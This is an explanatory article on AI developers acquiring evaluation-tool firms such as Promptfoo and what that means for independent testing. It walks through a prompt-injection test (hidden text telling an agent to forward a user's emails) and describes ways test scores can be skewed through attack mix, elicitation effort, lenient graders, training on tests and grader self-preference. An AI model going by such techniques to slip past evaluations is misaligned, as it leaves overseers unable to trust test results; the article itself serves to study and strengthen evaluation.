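# AI developers' ownership of evaluation tools and the independence of evaluation

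## How AI models are tested and who owns the testing tools

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Developers, the companies that train AI models and offer them to others, run evaluations before they release a model. Businesses run them before they give a model access to their customers or data, and some governments run them to judge whether a model could endanger the public. Evaluations require specialised software, and a number of small firms emerged to supply it. In 2025 and 2026, several large developers bought such firms, invested in them or hired their staff. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, agreed to buy Promptfoo, a platform used to test models from both OpenAI and its rivals.

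A developer that owns the testing tools has an interest in how its models score. Its ownership could weaken the independence of evaluation, meaning the evaluator's freedom to choose methods, interpret results and report them without undue influence from the party being tested. Whether it does depends on who designs the test, who decides which results to publish, and what reasons outsiders have to believe them. Credit-rating agencies and product-testing laboratories have dealt with similar problems for much longer than AI companies have.

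### The parts of a test

Suppose a company wants to deploy an AI agent, a system that uses a model to take actions such as browsing the web and sending email. The company worries that a stranger could hide instructions in a web page and that the agent would follow them as if they came from its user. Security specialists call this attack prompt injection.

The tester starts by writing tasks and attacks. An ordinary task might be to read a hotel's web page and email the user a summary. To create an attack, the tester copies the page and adds white text on a white background, telling the agent to forward the user's last ten emails to an outside address. One page is little evidence, so the tester might make 200, varying the wording, the position of the text and the attacker's goal. Clean pages are also useful, because an agent that refused to read anything would resist every attack but couldn't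 do its tasks.

Promptfoo is one program that runs such tests. The tester puts prompts, expected outputs and scoring criteria into a configuration file, and the program runs the prompts on one or more models and records the responses, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). Promptfoo can also generate attacks, which is called red-teaming when testers attack their own systems. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* describes specialised models that talk to the customer's application as an attacker would. When an attack succeeds, the platform records it, analyses why it worked and refines the next attempt accordingly.

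The software needs a computing environment to run in. For the hotel test, this would include a fake inbox, a mail server that delivers nothing to the outside world, the doctored pages and a connection to the model, which usually runs on the developer's own servers. Small choices in setting up the environment can determine the result. For example, an agent without an email tool would pass because it cannot leak email.

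A rule, a person or another AI model then grades each response as a pass or a fail. If the agent sends the stolen emails, a rule can detect this by searching the mail server's log for the attacker's address. It is harder to grade an agent that drafts the message and stops, or one that reports the odd text to the user and asks whether to follow it. Testers often use AI graders for these cases, but the graders also need to be checked. In a guide for users moving their tests to Promptfoo from an older tool, OpenAI (2026) warned them to validate any grader they had rebuilt, especially an AI one, before relying on it.

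If the agent leaks emails on 6 of the 200 pages, or 3 per cent, whether it passes depends on the limit someone has set. It goes live if the limit is 5 per cent and back to the engineers if the limit is 1 per cent. The last part of the evaluation is the report. According to CX Today's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo to Embed Security in AI Agents*, Promptfoo's report shows where the model fails or behaves unpredictably. A report may stay with the engineering team or go to a customer, a regulator or the public.

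The test sets, software, environment and graders make up the evaluation tooling. People use its output to decide the pass mark and what to report, and OpenAI's documentation describes evaluations as tests against criteria that the user specifies. A company that buys a testing tool gains control of its defaults, which apply whenever users specify nothing, but users can still decide what counts as a pass. According to the commentary site TinyFish, Promptfoo's default red-team grader already ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 when the deal was announced.

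### Who tests, and with whose tools

In first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own model. In second-party evaluation, a contractor or customer of the developer tests it, and in third-party evaluation, a body with no stake in the result does. The UK government's AI Security Institute is an example of a third party. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced systems are.

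Companies use the term more loosely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as those meant to confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. The definition places no conditions on the assessor's financial interests, although OpenAI calls such assessments independent.

These labels all identify who runs the test, but not who made the tools. A bank that uses Promptfoo to test an agent built on an OpenAI model is a customer carrying out a second-party evaluation, just as it was before OpenAI bought Promptfoo. Since the purchase, though, the company that makes the model also makes the testing tool. Economists call one company's ownership of successive stages of production vertical integration, and here the stages are the model and the tools that test it.

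### OpenAI and Promptfoo

Promptfoo began as a spare-time project. Ian Webster led the engineering team for language models at Discord, a chat service, and found that existing security scanners could not handle attacks such as prompt injection, The Next Web reported. He wrote a tool that could and released it as open source, so anyone could read and reuse the code. In 2024 he and Michael D'Angelo turned the project into a company.

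Promptfoo spread quickly. In their statement on the sale, *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo wrote that more than 350,000 programmers had used the tool, with 130,000 active each month, as had teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. The number of large paying customers was probably smaller. In July 2025 the company said that just over 30 Fortune 500 firms were running its enterprise platform in production. Users included teams at OpenAI's competitors Anthropic and Google, according to Promptfoo's website, as cited by The Next Web. Promptfoo had a team of 23 people. The parties did not disclose a price, but CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* gave an estimated valuation of about $119 million from the data firm PitchBook.

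On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it planned to use the purchase to build automated security testing and red-teaming into Frontier, its platform on which businesses build and run AI agents. OpenAI had launched Frontier the month before, with Uber, State Farm and Intuit among the early customers. The tests would cover prompt injection, data leaks, misuse of tools and agents that break company policy. OpenAI also planned to connect the tests to the customer's development process, so that engineers would find problems earlier, and to add reporting that lets an organisation document its testing and meet compliance demands. A Frontier customer would then get the model, the agent platform, the safety test and the compliance record from one supplier.

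OpenAI promised to continue building the open-source project, and in a post on X it pledged to keep the current licence and support existing customers. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, addressed rival models in their own statement, promising continued support for "a diverse range of providers and models". OpenAI's announcement does not include a similar commitment.

Both companies said that the deal would close subject to customary conditions. It seems to have closed within about a week, since a notice in Promptfoo's introductory file, dated 16 March 2026, reported that the project had joined OpenAI. The main promises have held so far. Cankurt's product review *Promptfoo*, updated in November 2026, still listed a free core under the permissive MIT licence and connections to models from Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI. The project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, where Promptfoo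 now appears as part of OpenAI, lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as users. Anthropic has evidently not been cut off from the tool, though what an open licence can protect is a separate question.

The purchase also changed what OpenAI offers its other customers. OpenAI had its own testing product, Evals, which could also test external models. On 3 June 2026 it announced that it was winding Evals down, with shutdown scheduled for 30 November, and recommended Promptfoo instead. Some users had trouble with the move. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one reply explained that the file a user had exported held only the results of a finished run, which is not enough to rebuild the test. However, customers who switched gained some control over their tests, because Evals kept tests and results on OpenAI's platform, while Promptfoo keeps the test in a file that users can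 store with their own code and run on their own machines.

### Context.ai and Humanloop

OpenAI had made a smaller move into evaluation in 2025, when it hired the team behind Context.ai, a company founded in 2023 by two former Google employees, Henry Scott-Green and Alex Gamble. Context.ai's software grouped transcripts of conversations with a model by topic, so that businesses could see how the model responded to different kinds of request, according to AI Chief's *OpenAI Acquires Context.ai Team to Advance AI Model Testing* (2025). McKay's *OpenAI Acqui-hires Context.ai Team to Boost Model Evaluation Efforts* reports that the founders went to OpenAI to work on evaluations and that Context.ai announced it would wind down its products.

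Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a similar deal with Humanloop in August 2025. Humanloop helped businesses manage their prompts and evaluate their AI applications, and its customers included Duolingo, Gusto and Vanta, according to Data Phoenix. All three co-founders and around a dozen engineers joined Anthropic. Bowden (2025) reported in *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team* that Anthropic did not acquire the company's assets or intellectual property, although Humanloop referred to an acquisition in its notice to customers.

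Humanloop stopped billing on 30 July and set the closure for 8 September, after which the platform and all data on it would be "permanently inaccessible" (Humanloop, 2025). In an email that a customer posted in BillinghamJ's *Tell HN*, Humanloop warned its users before the public announcement, to give them as much notice as it could. Even so, they had roughly six weeks to export their data and rebuild their tests elsewhere.

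In each hire, the developer gained people but no working product, so neither is vertical integration in the strict sense. Because the tools no longer exist, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot bias them in their own favor. However, businesses that had tested models with software from a firm unconnected to any developer had one fewer such firm to choose from.

### Meta and Scale AI

Scale AI is a much larger company whose main business is selling labelled data, the examples that human experts write or mark up for developers to train models on. It also had a research laboratory for evaluation, SEAL, and in May 2024 the company began publishing rankings of the leading models. Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) described the company as a "third-party model evaluator" and promised neutrality.

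The rankings depended on keeping the questions secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them. Once a tester has put questions to one of a developer's models, the developer can see them in its server logs. Scale therefore added a model to the rankings by default only if no model from the same developer had been tested on that set of questions before. It made exceptions for major launches but greyed out those entries and noted the risk.

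FedScoop reported that the US AI Safety Institute, then the US government's testing body, chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. The institute and Scale were to develop the criteria together. Testing was voluntary, and Scale said developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute.

In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale. The shares carry no votes (Axios, *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake*, 2025), so they give Meta no formal say in how Scale tests anything. The companies' connection through Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder, is harder to dismiss. He left his job as Scale's chief executive to lead Meta's AI work, and Meta's new laboratory produced its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 (Kahn, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since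 hiring Alexandr Wang*, 2026). In December 2026 a Chinese-language report, Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), described Wang as both Meta's chief AI officer and the chairman of Scale, which ranks Meta's models against their competitors.

Other developers reacted at once, but their concern was data rather than rankings. Google dropped an arrangement worth $200 million a year because it did not want to share strategic information with a supplier close to Meta, R&D World reported. Microsoft and xAI were considering doing the same, according to Verdict. OpenAI had already reduced its reliance on Scale and said it would keep the company as one of many suppliers. Scale was not disinterested even before Meta became involved, because it was ranking the models of companies that paid it very large sums for data.

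The evaluation business survived. In September 2025 Scale launched another public ranking based on users' votes, and in March 2026 it expanded SEAL into a larger research group. *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026) claims that leading developers cite its tests when they release models. Governments have also kept working with Scale. In November 2026 Scale and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a test of legal reasoning that covers 19 models and 1,860 scenarios. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) presents the test as part of an effort to help governments assess AI systems independently.

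### Other buyers, and why companies buy

Some buyers of testing firms do not train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Cisco, the networking company, bought Galileo in 2026. Galileo's products evaluate a model's output, monitor AI applications in use and block unwanted behaviour, as TechTarget's *Cisco Galileo buy reflects blurring lines in AI observability* explains. Cisco has since completed the deal, and its subsidiary Splunk now sells the product as Splunk Agent Observability. Galileo's users depend on a new owner's plans, as Promptfoo's do. But Cisco does not lose a frontier-model sale when an OpenAI or Anthropic model scores poorly, so the purchase does not raise the same conflict of interest.

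Developers have several commercial reasons for these deals. Large businesses want proof of testing before they let an agent touch live systems, and Promptfoo's founders had found that security and safety risks most often stopped such projects. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) quotes an analyst at the Futurum Group, Ashley, who expected suppliers without built-in controls to face slower purchasing and harder questions: "That gap closes through acquisition or it closes through lost deals." Buying a tool that customers already know is quicker than building one. Hiring a small team brings in scarce skills, which developers also need for their own safety testing, and Meta wanted Wang to help revive its AI research. A developer could buy a testing firm for these reasons without wanting flattering results, but it would still have an interest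 in the scores, and competitors have begun to use this in their marketing. LayerLens' *The Company That Builds the Agent Should Not Grade Its Homework* promotes a rival testing product by arguing that an evaluator's income should not depend on how well the tested models perform.

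## What it means for an evaluation to be independent

LayerLens's rule covers only money, so an evaluator could follow it and still need the developer's permission to publish, or have only the developer's software to test with. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independence more broadly. Neither the developer nor whoever supplies the infrastructure may exert undue influence. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and their organisation must last long enough to keep testing as models change.

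Including suppliers in the definition matters for developer-owned tools. A bank that tests an Anthropic model with Promptfoo gets its testing software from OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic.

The word "undue" is harder to define, because developers influence almost every serious test of their models. If a developer points out that the tester's fake inbox was set up wrongly, the result changes, as it should. If the developer hints that a harsh report would be the tester's last, the result may also change, but this influence is undue because it has nothing to do with the model.

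### Accuracy, competence, access and transparency

An independent evaluation can be wrong, because independence describes the tester's relationship with interested parties and doesn't guarantee that the result matches how the model behaves. A tester with no ties to any company might forget to give the hotel agent an email tool, and then report that it never leaks email.

Competence is also separate from independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which reports on a workshop held by the EU's AI Office, covers outside evaluators' qualifications and their independence as two subjects. The two can conflict in practice, since many people who know how to test a frontier model learned to do it at a developer.

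Access is what the evaluator gets to see and use. Researchers who can only send prompts to a public model may learn little, even if they are entirely free to publish, while evaluators working inside the company may learn a great deal but be allowed to publish only some of it. In September 2026, after leading developers had committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* addressed how to make the results useful.

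An evaluation can be independent without being transparent. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions existed. So METR may have reached its view freely, but readers cannot follow how it did so. A developer could also publish every prompt and score from its own test, which would make the test transparent but not independent.

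### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors, who check companies' accounts for investors, have long used "independent" in two senses. An auditor is independent in fact if no outside pressure affects their judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would see no reason to doubt that judgement. Nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, so many of the rules concern things outsiders can check, such as shareholdings, fees, former jobs and family ties. Even an honest auditor would break these rules by owning shares in a client.

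Some AI evaluators have adopted similar language. The non-profit evaluator Transluce has an *Independence and Transparency Policy* covering funding and relationships that "could impact or appear to impact" its findings. Transluce received 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It took nothing directly from the companies. A reader of its report on an Anthropic model would reasonably want to know these figures, though they are not evidence that Transluce has softened a finding.

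Evidence about independence in fact is rarer, and it usually has to come from the evaluator. Although no developer owned METR, it acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good working relationships with developers had affected both the design of the exercise and smaller judgement calls. It still stood by its conclusions.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo made evaluations that use the tool appear less independent as soon as the deal closed. Whether they actually become less independent depends on what OpenAI does with the code.

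### Who designs the test and who controls its resources

Adan and colleagues built a framework called PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence) to work out how much freedom an evaluator has. Access covers the terms on which an evaluator can use computing and models, including time limits and restrictions on publishing. Adequacy is whether the arrangement is good enough for the test's purpose, both technically and in how well it fits the setting where people will use the system.

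Power over an evaluation has two parts. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to test it, and which scoring rules to use. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing, data, money and model access that the test needs. Adan and colleagues treat an evaluator as having infrastructure authority if no provider can withdraw these resources at will during the funded period. A charitable grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own, while free credits from a cloud company count only in part. The two kinds of authority combine to give four configurations.

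| Configuration | Who designs the test | Who controls the infrastructure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, or both jointly | Others | Kenya's AI Safety Institute in international joint tests |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or no infrastructure is available | AfroBench, which tests models in 64 African languages |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, wholly or partly, on a limited budget | Lelapa AI, a South African company |
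| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office in a joint test |

The Kenyan case shows that an evaluator can do substantial work and still have little control over the evaluation. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, the Kenyan institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the lead institutes ran those tasks and scored them with their own instruments. Automated grading was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the Kenyans were among those best placed to notice the errors, but they had little say over the grader. The researchers point out that the records do not show that the division of work caused the errors. National wealth alone does not explain this division, since Canada has no documented role in running models in any of the three joint exercises the researchers examined.

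The researchers also studied twelve African evaluation projects. Where the evaluators designed the test but did not fully control the infrastructure, they reached partial independence at best. Only two projects, one run by Sunbird AI in Uganda and a South African one called SAfriSenti, reached high independence, and they were also the only two with full control of both the design and the infrastructure. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the sample is small and the researchers' definition of independence already included the ability to run and repeat tests, which guaranteed some link with infrastructure.

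The framework is still useful for Promptfoo, because a testing tool includes both infrastructure and design. Adan and colleagues count software for running and scoring tests as infrastructure, and the choice of metrics and automated scorers as design. Promptfoo's open licence protects users' access to the infrastructure, since OpenAI cannot take back a copy that someone has already downloaded. The default grader is a design choice, which OpenAI now makes for every user who does not select a different grader.

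### AEF-1 and its critic

The most detailed attempt to turn independence into rules for AI evaluators is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The Forum is a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND and SecureBio among the other founding members and records that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that its staff contributed to the standard, so evaluators helped write the rules by which others are to judge them.

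AEF-1 prohibits the company whose system is under test from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator. For several other ties, the standard relies on disclosure. Evaluators must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and clearly disclose potential conflicts with each evaluation. They must also report any equity that a competitor of the tested company holds in them. The checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the tested company or a direct competitor.

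Transluce's policy, which it wrote to fit AEF-1, allows it to accept payment from developers for evaluations as long as it discloses this, though it had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is stricter about outside evaluators who work inside developers. Under the Forum's conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. A flat fee would satisfy the payment rule, even if the evaluator hoped for another contract.

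Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) responded to that letter by describing the close financial and staffing ties between the Forum's members and the AI industry. People involved in the project then pointed him to AEF-1. His second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on 3 December, argues that AEF-1's wording leaves large gaps.

Bak-Coleman first objects to the word "simultaneously" in the checklist's question about employment. An evaluator who left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it or is considering a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually look back further. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman cites METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while the checklist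 recorded no simultaneous employment. He is right about the question, but he learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures. METR therefore seems to have volunteered what the question did not require. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts arguably covered the talks, though a less scrupulous evaluator could read that duty more narrowly.

The rule against control also leaves out competitors. It covers only control by the company under test, so OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic's models without breaking it. Bak-Coleman's closest real example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an assessor in November 2026 and in which Anthropic had invested in 2025. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the work because of it. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and the public announcements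 do not establish whether it does.

He also objects to the treatment of relatives. In his invented example, an evaluator has given his shares in a developer to his sister, who still works for that developer, and no specific question on the checklist would catch this. He also complains that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce's policy illustrates the donor problem, as it reports gifts from "developer employees", defined as people employed by a developer when they gave the money. Someone who had left Anthropic with a large shareholding the week before would not count.

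As of 5 December 2026, the Forum does not appear to have replied to the second post, published two days earlier. Most of these gaps look easy to close. The Forum could add a look-back period, extend the ban on control to competitors, and ask about siblings and donors' shares. The hope of being invited back is harder to address, because any evaluator who needs a developer's cooperation will have it, and disclosing it gives readers no new information.

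### Four difficult cases

Suppose a university laboratory tests an OpenAI model with Promptfoo and leaves every setting at its default. OpenAI does not fund the laboratory and cannot stop it publishing. The laboratory would pass AEF-1's rule on control, and most people would call it a third party. Yet OpenAI's staff have chosen the default grader and the way the software generates attacks. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, says outside assessments can, among other things, confirm an existing evaluation and add "robust methodological independence". The laboratory has confirmed an evaluation by showing that an outsider who runs the test gets this result, which rules out a developer inventing its scores. It has not shown that the test is a good one, unless its researchers examined the defaults and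 decided on the merits to keep them.

Suppose the laboratory now changes the grader. The default grader checked only emails the agent had sent, and it counted 6 leaks in the 200 hotel pages, or 3 per cent. The researchers decide that drafting the stolen message without sending it is also a failure, and they find eight such cases. The rate rises to 7 per cent, so an agent that passed under a 5 per cent limit now fails. The evaluation is more independent than before because the laboratory now decides what counts as a pass, but it is not necessarily more accurate. The new grader could count harmless drafts as leaks, and the laboratory can no longer compare its figure directly with those of people who used the default.

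In the reverse case, an in-house team produces results that anyone can reproduce. The developer pays the team and can overrule it, so the evaluation is first-party and not independent in either of the auditors' senses. PAAI is little help here because it measures whether evaluators control their resources, not whether they have a stake in the result. When Lelapa AI benchmarked its own model, Adan and colleagues rated its independence as partial because Microsoft had supplied free computing credits, not because the company was testing its own product. Still, if the team publishes the prompts, code and grader, and outsiders get the same numbers, readers have good reason to believe those numbers without trusting the team. They would still not know which other tests the team ran and did not publish.

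An evaluator owned by the developer's competitor is likely to be biased against the developer. AEF-1 would let it test the developer's models if it disclosed the ownership. The Forum's open letter would not let it work inside a developer, because no frontier company may own an evaluator that does. The letter's rule is better, because the owner gains when a rival fails. Readers should therefore be most suspicious of this evaluator's bad results. A good result would be unusually convincing, because the evaluator had a strong incentive to look for faults and reported few. Promptfoo is in a similar position when someone uses it on an Anthropic or Google model, although in that case the competitor owns the tool and the person running it may have no stake in the result.

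### The argument against ownership

The case that developers should not own the tools rests on four premises:

1. Whoever controls the evaluation tooling makes choices that affect the results.
2. The developer gains from favourable results.
3. Outsiders cannot easily see or correct those choices.
4. Reputation, law and competition do not restrain the developer enough.

Therefore, a developer's ownership of the tools compromises the independence of evaluation.

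The conclusion applies mainly to tests that others run with the tools, such as banks, universities and governments, because they have more independence to lose. A developer's tests of its own models were never independent, although using an outside firm's grader did put one part of the design beyond the developer's control.

The claim that choices about tools affect results would be false if scores and verdicts barely changed when testers swapped in other reasonable graders, attacks and environments. The hotel example shows only that a verdict can flip, and experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

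Whether a developer gains from favourable results depends on what the results are for. Engineers looking for faults before a launch gain nothing from a test that misses them. A developer is much more likely to gain when the results go to a customer or a regulator. Even then, it would not gain if scores had no effect on what customers bought or regulators allowed, or if the losses from later failures usually outweighed the sales gained from an overly favourable score.

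Promptfoo is the best evidence against the premise that outsiders cannot see or correct the choices, since anyone can read its code and replace its grader. But refuting the premise would require showing that people do this often enough to catch a slanted default, because the possibility alone does not protect users who keep the default settings. The premise is stronger for secret test sets, software that runs only on the developer's servers, and AI graders whose inner workings the developer does not publish.

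The claim that restraints are weak would be wrong if developers that published slanted results were regularly caught and then lost customers, paid penalties or fell behind rivals. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of 136 legal provisions provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party, with some providing for both. This suggests that the law restrains developers only lightly in those jurisdictions, though a law that lets a company assess itself can still punish it for lying. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, saying that safety claims for AI systems rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, because the UK's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models.

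An auditor would not need all four premises to question a developer's independence. Auditing rules forbid auditors from owning shares in a client, even if they have strong reasons to protect their reputation, because the shareholding alone gives investors cause for doubt. By that standard, a developer's financial interest and its control over choices that outsiders cannot easily check are enough to damage independence in appearance. The premise that restraints are weak matters for the more serious charge that ownership will actually change the results.

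Even if all four premises are true, any particular result may still be correct. Suppose that 90 of every 100 agents on the market are safe, and that a tester passes every agent. Its verdicts are correct 90 per cent of the time, but a buyer who already knew that figure learns nothing from a pass, because the unsafe agents get one too. To show that a particular pass is mistaken, someone has to test that agent again.

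## How control of the tools can change a test result

The owner of a testing tool can change a model's score without changing the model. Each stage of the hotel agent's evaluation involves a decision that the owner makes or influences through the tool's defaults. Most of these decisions have several defensible options, so an owner could act in good faith and still produce a tool that favors the owner's models.

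### Choices that move a score

The owner of an evaluation tool decides which risks it tests for. Promptfoo sorts its attacks into plugins, which cover risks such as biased answers, bad medical advice and hidden instructions. If no plugin covers instructions hidden in a calendar invitation, an agent that obeys them can still get a clean report. Engineers tend to write tests for failures they have already seen. At OpenAI, many of those will be failures of the company's own models, which it will often have fixed by the next release. The tool could therefore test most thoroughly for problems that OpenAI has already solved.

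The tool's owner can also change the result by changing the mix of attacks. Suppose an agent fails 60 of 1,000 attacks, or 6 per cent. If the owner adds 500 attacks of an old kind that no longer works on anything, the agent fails 60 of 1,500, or 4 per cent. It now passes a test that allows a 5 per cent failure rate, although it is no safer.

Weak attacks also produce good scores. Promptfoo tells users in *About the Grader* that its hosted service writes "significantly better attacks than local models". A bank that runs everything on its own machines, perhaps to avoid depending on OpenAI, would probably see fewer failures from the same agent.

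In a test of ability, the tester has to decide how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance. Evaluators call this elicitation. A model that fails a hacking task with a basic prompt may succeed with better instructions, better tools and more attempts. The difference is large enough that Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gave separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on tests including software engineering and cybersecurity. A developer has a strong reason to put in that effort when it wants to advertise a model's coding. It has less reason when a high score would mean the model is too dangerous to release, and a team short of time might stop early without meaning to hide anything.

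Developers often set the threshold between passing and failing in tests for the most dangerous capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers have published safety frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to change after a bad result, but the company whose model is being tested still chooses it.

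Finally, a developer that has the test can train on it. It could train a model directly on the questions and answers, a worry that critics raised about FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for. Ordinary safety work could also affect the result, less obviously. OpenAI's engineers might use Promptfoo to attack a new model, then train the model to resist those attacks. The model would be safer against them, but its Promptfoo score would probably improve more than its resistance to other attacks. A rival's model without that training would look worse by comparison. This is a realistic possibility because Webster and D'Angelo said they would integrate Promptfoo's core technology "within the model and infrastructure layers" at OpenAI.

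### A grader that misses failures

Suppose the hotel agent faces 1,000 attacks and actually fails 60 of them. One grader catches 90 per cent of failures, so it finds 54 and reports a failure rate of 5.4 per cent. Another catches 70 per cent, so it finds 42 and reports 4.2 per cent. If the limit is 5 per cent, the agent fails the test with the first grader and passes with the second.

If a grader raises no false alarms, the rate it reports is the true rate multiplied by the share of failures it catches. This agent passes if that share drops below five sixths, or about 83 per cent. False alarms raise the reported rate. If the weaker grader also wrongly flagged 10 of the 940 safe responses, it would report 5.2 per cent, and the agent would fail partly because of responses that were safe.

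A bigger test wouldn't solve the problem. With 1,000 attacks, chance could easily move the reported rate by a percentage point. Using 100,000 attacks would remove most of that variation, but the weaker grader would still miss 30 per cent of failures and report a rate of about 4.2 per cent. To correct the figure, someone has to check a sample of responses by hand, including ones the grader passed, and estimate how many failures it misses.

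The choice between these two graders changes the verdict only for agents with true failure rates between roughly 5.6 and 7.1 per cent. An agent with a true failure rate of 20 per cent fails the test under both graders, and one with a rate of 2 per cent passes under both. However, developers and their customers have reason to stop fixing an agent once it meets the limit, so many agents may end up close to it.

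### Promptfoo's defaults

Promptfoo's default grader for red-team tests was still GPT-5 in May 2026, two months after OpenAI bought the company. Users can replace the grader or give it examples and written guidance. The guidance overrides the default criteria where the two conflict. The grader also relies on the user's description of the application's purpose, and Promptfoo says descriptions with too little detail are a common cause of wrong verdicts. Users can also change individual results from fail to pass by hand, so both they and OpenAI could skew a score.

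By default, the attacks also come from OpenAI or a company it owns. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, as of October 2026, describes three cases. If the user has no OpenAI account, Promptfoo's servers generate the attacks and do the grading. If the user has stored an OpenAI API key, both tasks go through that OpenAI account. If the user is signed in to ChatGPT through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, both can go through that ChatGPT account.

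On the first route, Promptfoo receives the user's email address, the description of the application and the test settings. For grading, it also receives each prompt, the application's response and the criteria. The application runs wherever the user has put it, and Promptfoo doesn't collect passwords or keys unless the user types them into certain forms. A company testing an agent built on a model from one of OpenAI's rivals still sends a record of the agent's weaknesses to an OpenAI subsidiary, and has to trust OpenAI not to study that record or train on it.

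Users can switch to other models for much of this work, but many plugins and attack methods run only on Promptfoo's servers, including the plugin for indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack in the hotel example. This limits the protection the open licence gives, because even a bank that downloaded its copy in 2025 relies on OpenAI's subsidiary to write the attacks it may care about most. However, Promptfoo sells an enterprise version that runs every plugin inside the customer's own network.

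The sale of Promptfoo changed who owns its servers, but it is hard to tell how much its handling of data changed after March 2026. In an August 2025 copy, Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions* said that all data stayed on the user's machine unless the user chose to share it, and that the team had no access to requests or responses. By July 2026, the page said that data could leave the machine through hosted generation, hosted grading and several other features. A copy of the project's history on DagsHub, also from August 2025, lists an edit about seven months earlier that added the user's email to requests for remote processing. Promptfoo was therefore already sending some data to its servers more than a year before the sale. The new owner may have changed how data is handled, or the later wording may simply be more accurate.

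### Self-preference in AI graders

A GPT-5 grader would give OpenAI an advantage if AI models rated the work of related models too highly. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng raised this possibility in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), which found that models judging summaries of news articles tended to prefer their own. The preference was correlated with how well a model could recognise its own writing.

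A model might prefer its own answers because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared the score a grader gave its own answer with a separate "gold" judgement of that answer's quality. It counted only the difference as self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that gets a question wrong is often bad at grading answers to it. It may pick its own wrong answer because it is guessing, and a researcher would record this as bias. The team therefore took questions on which the grader's answer was wrong or inferior and replaced that answer with a similarly poor one from another model. If the grader chose the replacement just as often, it had no special preference for its own answer.

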